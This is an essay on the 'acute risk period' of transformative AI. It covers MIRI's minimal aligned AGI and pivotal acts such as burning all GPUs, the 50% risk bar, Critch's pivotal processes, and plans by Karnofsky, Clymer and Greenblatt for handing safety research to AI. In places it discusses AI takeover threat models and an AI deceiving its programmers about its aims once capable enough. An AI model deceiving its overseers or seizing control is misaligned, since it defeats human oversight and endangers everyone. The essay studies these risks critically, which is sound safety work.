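# The acute risk period of transformative AI and the level of risk worth accepting

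## What the acute risk period is and when it ends

The acute risk period is the time when someone could destroy civilisation by using advanced AI or losing control of it, and nothing yet reliably prevents this. Two practical questions are how long the danger lasts once AI can transform the world, and how much risk is worth accepting to end it. A developer who launches a risky system may end the danger or cause the disaster, but holding the system back leaves the world exposed for longer to everyone else's systems.

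Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that automated most of chemistry and nothing else might be transformative without being AGI or superintelligence, so transformative AI and AGI could arrive years apart.

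Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of that potential. It can be extinction, but it can also leave survivors, and in an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of people reduced forever to foraging on a ruined planet and of a totalitarian regime that enslaves the whole world. *What is existential security* collects his main passages on existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a narrower definition, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero.

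The difference affects what counts as the end of the acute risk period. If a company or a state shut down every rival AI project and then ruled everybody permanently, it would have prevented extinction by AI, but on Ord's definition it could still have caused an existential catastrophe.

### State risk and transition risk

Danger can depend on time in two ways, and the argument about when to deploy requires distinguishing them. The distinction appears to originate with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, although some mentions of it are older.

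State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, which gives people a reason to hurry out of it. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and it generally doesn't grow with the time the move takes. Whether transition risk is a reason to hurry or to delay depends on what people could do with the extra time.

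In symbols, let d be the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe while the world waits, and let p be the transition risk of the step that would end the wait. If the world waits T years and then takes the step, its chance of coming through both is

(1 − d)^T × (1 − p).

Waiting shrinks the left-hand factor. It is worth doing only if it also makes p smaller, and by enough to compensate.

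2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that running some dangerous experiments earlier leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments running at once, going faster adds transition risk. The date of a launch and the haste of the work before it are therefore separate matters, though in practice earlier launches tend to involve more haste.

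The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That seems right for the launch of a superintelligence, but AI also creates state risks. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for people who want to cause a catastrophe to do so, and that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers. These are state risks because they last as long as the technology is around and defences are poor. When a laboratory decides whether to launch, its own system therefore contributes to p, while everyone else's systems contribute to d.

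### MIRI's chain from a good future back to the present

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gave the phrase "acute risk period" a specific role in a plan it published with its 2017 fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from an assumed good outcome, asking what would most likely lead to it and then repeating the question for each answer.

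The argument starts from the goal of the best long-run future that humanity could work out and bring about for all sentient beings. Nobody can currently say much about what that future would look like, and anyone who rushed to lock in a particular picture of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. A good future therefore requires a stable period first, in which the people responsible can improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem of how to make a fully autonomous AI pursue what people actually want.

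A stable period in turn requires that the acute risk period has ended. MIRI argued that if AGI has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond quickly. It expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go very badly if people made them in a hurry, so it put ending the emergency before answering philosophical questions about that future.

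MIRI expected that someone would need a risk-mitigating technology to end the acute risk period, and it thought that several future technologies could serve. Its favoured way to get one in time was a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed for the job.

MIRI described the most plausible story in which things turn out well, but did not claim that a good outcome was probable. Its argument also doesn't establish that only a technology could end the danger. MIRI couldn't see a likelier candidate, but added in a footnote that less likely routes also deserved some effort.

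Under the plan, the danger ends only when someone builds an aligned system and uses it to stop other people from building a dangerous one. Solving alignment is not enough, because other people could still build an unaligned AGI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* mentions advanced nanotechnology as the sort of capability involved. It says that people could in principle develop this technology without AGI, but that misaligned AGI would probably destroy them first. A reader commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes instead using AGI to build fast computer emulations of human brains and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers.

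Both proposals are examples of a pivotal act, a single AI-enabled action that ends the acute risk period. The *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* post disputes that the period has to end this way, since many people and institutions could each do part of the work. Coordinating them would take more effort, but the process might require less extreme risk-taking than one decisive act. If so, the period may have no identifiable last day, and the outcome may not depend on any single launch.

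The stable period may also be less stable than hoped. If a small group used its AI to keep everyone else from building dangerous systems, controls on one kind of chip would not work forever, because people can compute in other ways. The group would effectively be a world government, and it would be tempted to use its power for other purposes. The usual reply is that these dangers are real but smaller than those of letting AGI spread unchecked. That may well be true, but supporting it requires numbers, or at least reasons, for both risks.

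### Narrower and wider definitions

A stricter reading of MIRI's scheme limits the period to the time when someone could destroy the world very soon after learning how to build AGI, or after computing hardware reaches the necessary scale. The stable period starts when nobody can destroy the world with AGI any longer, and lasts until humanity has worked out how to make the long-term future go well. On this reading, the acute risk period could be very short. By one estimate, a handful of actors would have AGI for three months to two years, in the best case, before too many others had it for everyone to keep showing restraint, and whatever ends the danger would have to happen in that time.

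The LessWrong wiki, run by an online forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the acute risk period far more broadly. It is the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether through nuclear war or through an AGI that quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. It ends when humanity is technologically and civilisationally mature and has spread far enough across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The entry is a stub that its author hoped someone would expand, so it isn't an authoritative definition, but it shows that people use the phrase for periods ranging from a few months to several centuries.

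The broad version is close to an older idea, the "time of perils." The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1994 that humanity was living through such a time, in which a species on Earth could for the first time either destroy itself or secure its future by spreading to other planets. *Charting the precipice* credits the general idea to Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. The philosopher John Leslie thought in 1998 that the next 150 years would be gravely dangerous, but that if humanity survived them, it would have an excellent chance of lasting for many more millennia.

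Ord's precipice is a similar idea. He told Fitch that it began when the atomic bomb raised the risks humanity poses to itself above the natural ones. It ends when humanity reaches what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. Ord places a "long reflection" after that, a time for working out what humanity should do with its future, and only then the achievement of its potential. MIRI also puts safety first, then reflection, then the long-run future.

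| Usage | Start | End | Dangers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AGI has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades | Someone uses a risk-mitigating technology | Chiefly AGI |
| Stricter reading of MIRI's scheme | Someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI | Nobody can destroy the world with AGI | AGI only |
| LessWrong | Destroying all of civilisation becomes possible | Maturity and settlement across the stars | Nuclear war, AGI and anything else on that scale |
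| Sagan's time of perils | A species becomes able to destroy itself | It secures its future by spreading to other planets | Self-inflicted dangers generally |
| Ord's precipice | The atomic bomb | Existential risk is low and stays low | All existential risks |

### What "low and stays low" requires

Existential security is the most exact of these end points because Ord gives a calculation for it. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has survived so far. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

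Now suppose that the risk falls by a tenth each century: 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on without end. The chance of surviving every one of those centuries is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

Because the risks form a shrinking series, their total is bounded at about 10%, which gives humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to a fixed budget of risk for the whole future, with each generation using up some of it.

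*What is existential security* adds a qualification missing from Ord's wording, that a constant risk is good enough if it is tiny and the future is finite. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year over a trillion years totals about 1%. So the requirement is that total risk over all time should be small, and a steady decline is one way to meet it.

Ord also gives reasons to think the risk can decline without ever-increasing effort. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks protect later centuries as well as the present one. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case humanity would eventually stop finding new ones.

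Whether any such safe condition will follow the acute risk period is a separate question. Ord puts the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) argues that across a range of models, such pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Surviving the present danger has enormous value only if the danger afterwards is much smaller. If the risk were one in six in every century, humanity would last about six centuries on average, and getting safely through this one would add only a few more.

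According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's work, the case requires the period of elevated risk to last less than 50 centuries and the risk after it to stay below 1% per century. Thorstad examines three arguments that this will happen and finds none of them convincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, which Sagan, Bostrom and Ord all suggest but nobody has stated precisely. In the abstract he posted on the EA Forum, Thorstad limits his scepticism to arguments that do not appeal to AI, which he says are too weak to support the kind of time of perils that the case requires.

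The argument then depends mostly on AI. *Charting the precipice* describes this version, in which aligned AI makes a very long and valuable future possible, while unaligned AI probably kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. On this view, AI is both the main source of danger and the main way out of it, which explains why some of the people who fear AI most want a particular kind of AI built.

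Thorstad's objection doesn't settle the deployment question. If no arrangement within humanity's reach would drive the risk very low, the future is probably short whatever anyone does. A decision-maker who cares about the long-run future can therefore reasonably focus on the worlds in which such an arrangement exists, as long as she discounts for the chance that it doesn't. Someone who would accept a 10% chance of disaster for a guaranteed exit from the acute risk period should accept a lower chance when the exit is uncertain.

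Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that the acute risk period might end without any decisive technology, once society has grown rich enough to be willing to spend heavily on safety. On this account, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run. He allowed that a catastrophe may still be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

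### Why the choice of definition matters

How the acute risk period is defined can reverse a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI in other people's hands carries a yearly hazard of 0.2%, and that nuclear war and engineered pandemics together add another 0.1%. A laboratory has an AI that would end the danger from other AIs. Launching it today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and twenty more years of safety work would reduce that to 5%.

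If we count only the risk from AI, waiting twenty years for a safer launch is better than launching now. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.998^20 × 0.95, or about 91.3%, compared with 90% for launching now. If we also count the risk of nuclear war and pandemics during the wait, that chance falls to about 89.5%, which makes launching now slightly better.

The second calculation is fair only if launching would also end the danger from nuclear war and pandemics. If it wouldn't, those hazards continue for the same twenty years after an early launch, the 90% drops to about 88.2%, and waiting is again the better choice. Defining the period more broadly therefore makes waiting look riskier, but the added risk is a reason to launch only to the extent that launching would remove it. Writers who count nuclear war against delay need to explain how their AI would prevent one.

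The end point also affects how much depends on the first deployment. Suppose that safety requires settling other star systems, that this takes two centuries after the launch, and that a yearly hazard of 0.1% persists throughout. That hazard alone reduces humanity's remaining chances by about 18%, whichever launch date the laboratory chose. The five-percentage-point difference between an early and a late launch still matters, but it is no longer the main consideration, and work on institutions that lower the remaining hazard starts to look comparatively good. With MIRI's end point, nearly everything depends on the first deployment because a success there closes the period, whereas with LessWrong's it is one dangerous step among several.

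### Whether the period has begun

Under the broad definitions, the acute risk period began long ago. Ord dates the precipice to the atomic bomb, and LessWrong's entry implies much the same. Under MIRI's wording, the start depends on a forecast, and in 2017 its staff were already planning on the assumption that AGI might cause a catastrophe within a few decades. The start is open to much debate only under the stricter reading, which requires that somebody be able to build AGI.

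At the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, disagreed on the grounds that people can still do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. A system could also be hopeless at running a vending machine and very good at AI research, which matters more to the timing of the acute risk period because, if AI can speed up the making of better AI, the interval between the first dangerous system and one that nobody can control may be short.

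The evidence from late 2026 on that point is mixed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, is starting to happen across the industry. But Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. These claims can both be true, because AI can take over a growing part of the work without doubling its pace if other steps, such as waiting for computing time or deciding which experiments are worth running, still slow it down. Interest in the question extends well beyond the companies' critics. Also in September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academic pioneers of AI who have long warned about its dangers, put their names to a paper on AI research by AI, together with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

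This suggests that the start of the period may be hard to recognise, though it doesn't show that the period has begun in the strict sense. If AI takes over its own development gradually, there may be no particular month in which somebody learns to build AGI. A laboratory that plans to begin its twenty years of careful waiting at that moment could find that some of those years have already passed.

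## Building only the AI needed to end the danger

A laboratory that doesn't have twenty years to spare can still make its problem easier by building only the AI needed to end the danger. This idea runs through the second half of the chain that MIRI published in 2017. The first half goes from a good long-run future back to a technology that ends the acute risk period, and the second half describes who might develop that technology and how.

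The plan rests on MIRI's beliefs that AGI would arrive before any other means of ending the danger and that it would be very hard to align. If both are right, whoever ends the danger will have to use an AGI, and should choose the easiest one to align that can do the job.

### From a short list of tasks to a choice of design

Step 5 of the chain is a "task-directed" AGI, which does particular jobs that people give it rather than remaking the world according to its own judgment. MIRI thought that if anyone could use early AGI safely, a project could safely automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, and that these would be enough to end the acute risk period. The project might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.

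Step 6 limits the AI to the capabilities that those tasks require, which makes it the minimal aligned AGI. MIRI expected such a system to come only from a well-run project that was ahead of its rivals (step 7a). Its conditions for a well-run project included tight security, secrecy about research, enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained the last two in the comments on his post *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He wrote that everyone in the chain of command should understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers shouldn't be able to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. The team should also be humble enough not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

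The lead matters because safety work takes time, and a team whose rivals are a month behind can't spend a year checking its system. In 2017 MIRI believed no existing project met all of its conditions.

The developers also have to understand their system as they build it (step 7b). MIRI wanted them to be able to explain what problem each part of the system is working on, how the parts interact, and why the whole is safe. It compared this to secure software, which engineers structure so that a security specialist can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes. The developers would have to state and check every basic assumption behind their explanation, and could change the system only in ways that kept such an explanation possible.

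MIRI doubted that anyone could add this understanding at the end. It expected most kinds of AGI to be impossible to align afterwards without delays of several years, so in step 8 leading researchers steer early towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI aimed its own research at this step. Some readers thought the whole chain was MIRI's organisational plan, so Bensinger explained that MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI.

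### Few capabilities and a great deal of alignment

MIRI wanted developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to a minimum. The phrase is easy to misread as "minimally aligned AGI", and at least two people came away thinking that MIRI wanted developers to do the bare minimum of alignment work and then deploy.

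Each capability that developers have to align adds some difficulty and new ways for something to go wrong. Suppose an AI has to design a device. If it can also predict how its operators will react to what it tells them, the developers must also make sure that it never uses this ability to mislead the operators. To use invented numbers, if each capability has an independent 2% chance of having an undetected fatal flaw, a system with ten capabilities has about an 82% chance of having no such flaw, and a system with fifty has about a 36% chance.

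An AI that is kept weak still needs to be aligned. Bensinger thought a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its developers intended. A reader asked him about a team that keeps its system small because it knows of an unsolved problem that it expects to appear only at a larger scale. Bensinger thought a team that relied heavily on this approach for its first AGI would probably be in a really bad state. He preferred a system that never searches for solutions to problems people don't want solved over one that searches and fails because it lacks the hardware.

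Later writing from MIRI makes a minimal AI look harder to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the best algorithms for the problems people want solved readily extend to problems they don't want solved. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If the abilities to do engineering and to predict human behaviour are linked in the same way, developers can't simply build one without the other. They might still be able to limit what the system tries to do, as Bensinger wanted, but that is itself an alignment problem.

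The AI also has to be powerful enough to end the danger. As Yudkowsky put it, a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI developers use to train and run their systems. He didn't recommend this, but offered it as a mild overestimate of the power needed to prevent every other AGI. He thought that this takes a lot of power, and that no system with that much power is safe merely because it is weak. Even the minimal system would therefore be able to kill everyone, and its developers would have to design it not to.

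### The 50% bar

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is very lax, since a launch that killed 900 million people wouldn't count as a failure.

He chose the number to answer critics who thought he was demanding perfection, such as a mathematical proof of safety or an AI with exactly human values. He was complaining that people weren't on course to build a powerful AGI that left any survivors. A stricter figure would probably have started arguments about how much safety is reasonable, which he considered irrelevant as long as existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone. He also expected the exact figure to make little difference. He thought practically all the difficulty lay in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that a team that managed this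 could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky's bar makes sense as a rule for deciding when to launch only given a pessimistic forecast, like his, of what happens otherwise. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding back means a 95% chance that somebody else's AGI kills everyone. Launching at a 49% risk then raises the chance of survival from 5% to 51%. If holding back carries only a 20% risk, the same launch lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 51%.

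### Why the exact bar might hardly matter

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, developed the second part of this reasoning in October 2022. He used Yudkowsky's bar as his definition of a "safe" AGI and argued that a team would most likely meet it by keeping the AGI too weak to be of much use. But if the AGI can end the acute risk period and still has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, the team has probably solved most of the alignment problem. It should then be easy to reduce the danger dramatically.

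Soares compared this to a probabilistic circuit, a device that uses randomness to compute an answer and is sometimes wrong. If a circuit gives the right answer 51% of the time, an engineer can run it about 13,500 times and take the majority answer, which will be 99% reliable. The comparison is loose because majority voting works only when each run makes its errors independently, and a wrong answer on one run does no harm. Copies of the same AI are likely to share the same flaw, and nobody could attempt a pivotal act 13,500 times. Yudkowsky attributed most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try, because a bad enough mistake leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

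The argument therefore depends on what alignment failures are like. It works if they are systematic, meaning that most of the danger has a common cause, because a method that removes that cause would then remove most of the danger.

Suppose a team's methods either mostly work, leaving a 1% risk of catastrophe, or mostly fail, leaving a 99% risk. If the team considers these equally likely, the overall risk is 50%. The team then runs a test that a sound system passes 95% of the time and an unsound one passes 5% of the time. Passing lowers the risk to about 6%, and passing a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to about 1.3%. In this example Soares is roughly right, since a team that meets a 50% bar needs only a couple of good test results to get close to a 1% bar. If the system fails the tests, the team learns that it has nothing safe to launch.

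Another team's system has 69 unrelated faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.99^69, or about 50%, so this team starts with the same risk as the first, but no single discovery will remove most of it. Fixing 34 of the faults still leaves a risk of about 30%. The team has to fix 64 to get below 5% and all but one to reach 1%, so a 1% limit is much harder for it to meet than a 50% limit. If each fault takes a month to fix, getting below 5% takes more than five years, far longer than the two years Yudkowsky allowed before other developers caught up.

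Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect failures to come together. An AI might start deceiving its programmers about its aims only once it was intelligent enough to do so, and he guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear even later. A rapid gain in capability could also break many safeguards at about the same time. He cited human evolution as a precedent, since natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and human behaviour served that end tolerably well for tens of thousands of years but stopped doing so after a burst of new technology, including contraception.

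These are reasons to think that bad methods fail comprehensively, but Soares also needs good ones to succeed comprehensively, and there is less evidence for that. Yudkowsky believed something like this. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work robustly, and thought that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has the textbook, and he offered it as a metaphor. MIRI's own case for minimality also counts somewhat against Soares, because if every added capability brings its own points of failure, at least some of the faults are separate.

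The truth could easily be a mixture. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its basic method is sound, and that even a system built on a sound method would have fifteen separate faults, each with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe. If an unsound method would certainly cause catastrophe, the total risk is about 48%, which meets Yudkowsky's bar. Establishing that the method is sound would cut the risk to 14%, but the team would then have to fix the faults one at a time to remove the remaining risk. So Soares's argument may be right about the first large reduction but wrong about how low the risk can quickly go.

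Even where a large reduction in risk is easy, a team has to take the time to make it. Soares wasn't recommending that anyone launch at 49%, but a team with a rival close behind might do so anyway. This is another reason MIRI wanted the careful project to have a long lead.

### Critch's objection to pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected that a plan for a pivotal act could do harm before anyone carried it out. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy everybody else's hardware. Critch rejected this conclusion but accepted both premises, amending the second to say that the world, rather than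 the first group, would be letting the other projects continue.

He pointed out that a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help regulate AI, so the company wouldn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

He also thought the plan would damage any organisation that adopted it. The company would need staff who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and such people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or, as the team grew, to trust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down. Departing employees would tell other companies what to expect. Those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety,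 and take more risks to get to AGI first.

Critch thought humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, to deal with an AGI that had escaped onto the internet. But he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning it. One commenter on the post replied that the important question isn't whether such intentions cause problems. That is fair up to a point, since a plan can cause serious problems and still be the best one available. But these problems directly affect the 50% bar, which is based on treating the danger from rivals as a fixed reason for a risky launch. On Critch's account, the plan makes the rivals more dangerous and shortens the lead it depends on.

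In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he instead proposed a "pivotal process", in which many institutions would divide the work. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install parts of it.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs because it was vaguer. This is a good criticism of the example, which Critch had admitted needed a lot more detail, but it doesn't address his warning about racing.

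Bensinger's reply was more conciliatory. He welcomed work on pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject, because humanity might need one. He also argued that a project can be "safer" in the sense of being less likely to cause a disaster itself, without making disaster less likely overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented any harm those tests might have done, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra partners and procedures might slow a careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group working out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process prevented it.

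He estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will have saved it. A critic in the same discussion gave about the same odds to planned pivotal acts. The critic attributed their disagreement to different views on how likely catastrophe was by default and whether many small changes could add up to a safe world. Neither had much evidence that could have changed the other's mind.

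Another reader suggested that the dispute was largely irrelevant, because a company with an aligned AGI could ask it whether an act or a process would be better. But the racing and mistrust that worried Critch would come before there was an AGI to ask, and a company whose system had only just met the 50% bar would have little reason to trust its answer.

### MIRI changes course

By the time Yudkowsky published his bar, MIRI had already lost confidence in its own attempt to make it reachable. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in the research directions it had started in 2017. The LessWrong version, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, quotes Soares's verdict that these directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep the organisation's main efforts there. The verdict applied to those new directions, and MIRI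 continued some of its older theoretical work.

In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction, and after the release of ChatGPT it had been surprised by how receptive the public and policymakers were to warnings about AI. Its new policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares now believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

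This reversed MIRI's ranking of the options without refuting the 2017 chain. Until shortly before the change, MIRI had put more hope in using aligned AI to keep dangerous AI from spreading, because an enforceable agreement seemed so difficult. Now it preferred to work through governments, which is closer to Critch's process than to a pivotal act by one laboratory. It still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

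## Handing safety research to barely transformative AI

Some researchers share MIRI's doubt that people can solve alignment in time, but conclude that AI should do most of the research. The first systems able to do this research would be "barely transformative", only just capable enough to count as transformative, and would probably have flaws. Deploying these early systems could still reduce the total risk if their work makes later, more powerful systems safer. Unlike MIRI's minimal aligned AGI, the first systems would mostly help people build better ones.

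### The deployment problem

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) described the "deployment problem" of a company close to building extremely powerful AI. Rushing could cause a catastrophe, but waiting could let somebody less careful go first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

Karnofsky (2022) had already analyzed the problem at greater length, using an imaginary, well-meaning company called Magma. Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. At first it works on alignment and security and seeks deals with its competitors. Once it is confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it deploys them to reduce "inaction risk", the risk that others deploy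 powerful, misaligned systems while Magma holds back. In the final phase, misaligned AI is no longer a major worry, though people may still use advanced technology to seize power.

Karnofsky suggested that Magma's systems could do alignment research, as people do now. They could also defend against other AI by patching security holes before hostile systems exploit them. They could monitor agreements. For example, two companies could each let the other's AI check their projects for signs of danger, with the AI built to report only the relevant facts. Finally, they could produce evidence to persuade other developers and governments to slow down, such as a detailed demonstration of how an AI might do harm.

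These uses require very different amounts of trust. People can test a security patch, and a demonstration of danger can be convincing even if it comes from an untrusted AI. Research on aligning a much smarter system is harder to check, and a mistake in it could be fatal. A developer could therefore reasonably let an imperfect system patch software long before trusting it to decide whether its successor is safe.

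Karnofsky thought that, in theory, a developer should deploy when the risks of not deploying are greater. But he expected developers would easily believe their own systems were safer than everyone else's. He could imagine Magma taking a real risk of deploying catastrophically misaligned AI because others were about to deploy something worse, but he thought this should be a last resort.

### When deployment lowers the total risk

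Let q be the chance that the barely transformative system itself causes a catastrophe. Let r₀ be the later risk of catastrophe if the developer holds the system back, and r₁ the later risk if the system does its work. Both include the danger from rivals. The chance of survival is 1 − r₀ without deployment and (1 − q) × (1 − r₁) with it, so deployment is better when

q × (1 − r₁) < r₀ − r₁.

In words, the system's own risk has to be smaller than the reduction in later risk that its work produces. The factor on the left relaxes this condition slightly, because an early catastrophe makes no difference in cases where a later one would have happened anyway.

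Suppose, using invented numbers, that the later risk is 30% without the AI's help and 20% with it, and that the AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Deploying it raises the chance of survival from 70% to 76%, and would be worthwhile as long as the AI's own risk was below 12.5%. If its research lowered the later risk only to 27%, deploying it would give about a 69% chance of survival, slightly worse than holding back. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, so a developer needs to know both how useful the AI's research will be and how likely the AI is to cause a catastrophe.

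Developers could easily misjudge both later risks. A company that holds its system back can still do safety research with its own staff or ask a government for more time, so comparing deployment with doing nothing overestimates r₀. Deployment can also raise r₁. Karnofsky warned that information about what the best AI can do might lead less careful developers to race harder.

### Clymer's three ways out

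Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, borrowed Magma for a more concrete plan in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). He gave the company three possible end states. It could reach "human researcher obsolescence", where it has trustworthy AI that does safety research better than its staff and can take over from them. It could help bring about a long, coordinated pause. Or it could choose "self-destruction" and give up its place at the frontier, if staying in the race would do more harm than good.

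Clymer recommends that, until AI substantially speeds up Magma's research, the company scale up its systems aggressively and spend most of its safety effort on raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing for extreme security. Clymer reasons that AI will later do far more safety research than people can do now, and that a company without a lead will have no time to use it.

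A company that scales aggressively gives its rivals a reason to do the same, which shortens the lead it was trying to gain. Any developer can also justify another risky launch by pointing to a worse competitor. Clymer's third end state, in which the company leaves the race, is a useful check on this reasoning, and it helps to decide beforehand what would make the company leave.

### What different amounts of time might buy

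How long a company can spend on safety depends on how much other people care about it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes five situations, from a world that cooperates to one where almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk. His Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified deal between the United States and China.

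| Plan | Political will | Lead time | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its own lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI, perhaps in a rough and ready way |
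| D | A small team inside the company, with little support | Little or none | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | None | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan E, about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. In Plan D, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. These percentages are his tentative judgements rather than the output of a model. They cover only takeover by misaligned AI, not the additional risk that people will use aligned AI to seize power.

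The figures don't isolate the effect of time. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies, more competent regulators and fewer reckless rivals, and these differences could account for much of the 38-point gap between Plans A and D. A company therefore can't use the figures to work out what another month of safety research is worth.

Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This makes sense if Plan A is very unlikely. But his estimates also make political work look valuable. If campaigners could make Plan A five percentage points more likely and Plan D five points less likely, the overall risk would fall by about 1.9 points. If Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, researchers would have to reduce its risk from 45% to about 41% to achieve the same reduction.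 It is hard to say which would be easier.

### Handing over

Plans C and D both lead to a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do safety research and make major decisions without checking most of the work. People would stop checking because it slows the work down. Suppose people would need 25 years to learn how to align a much smarter system, and the leading company is three months ahead. To finish within that lead, its AI would have to work a hundred times as fast as people do, which it couldn't do if it had to wait for someone to read everything it wrote.

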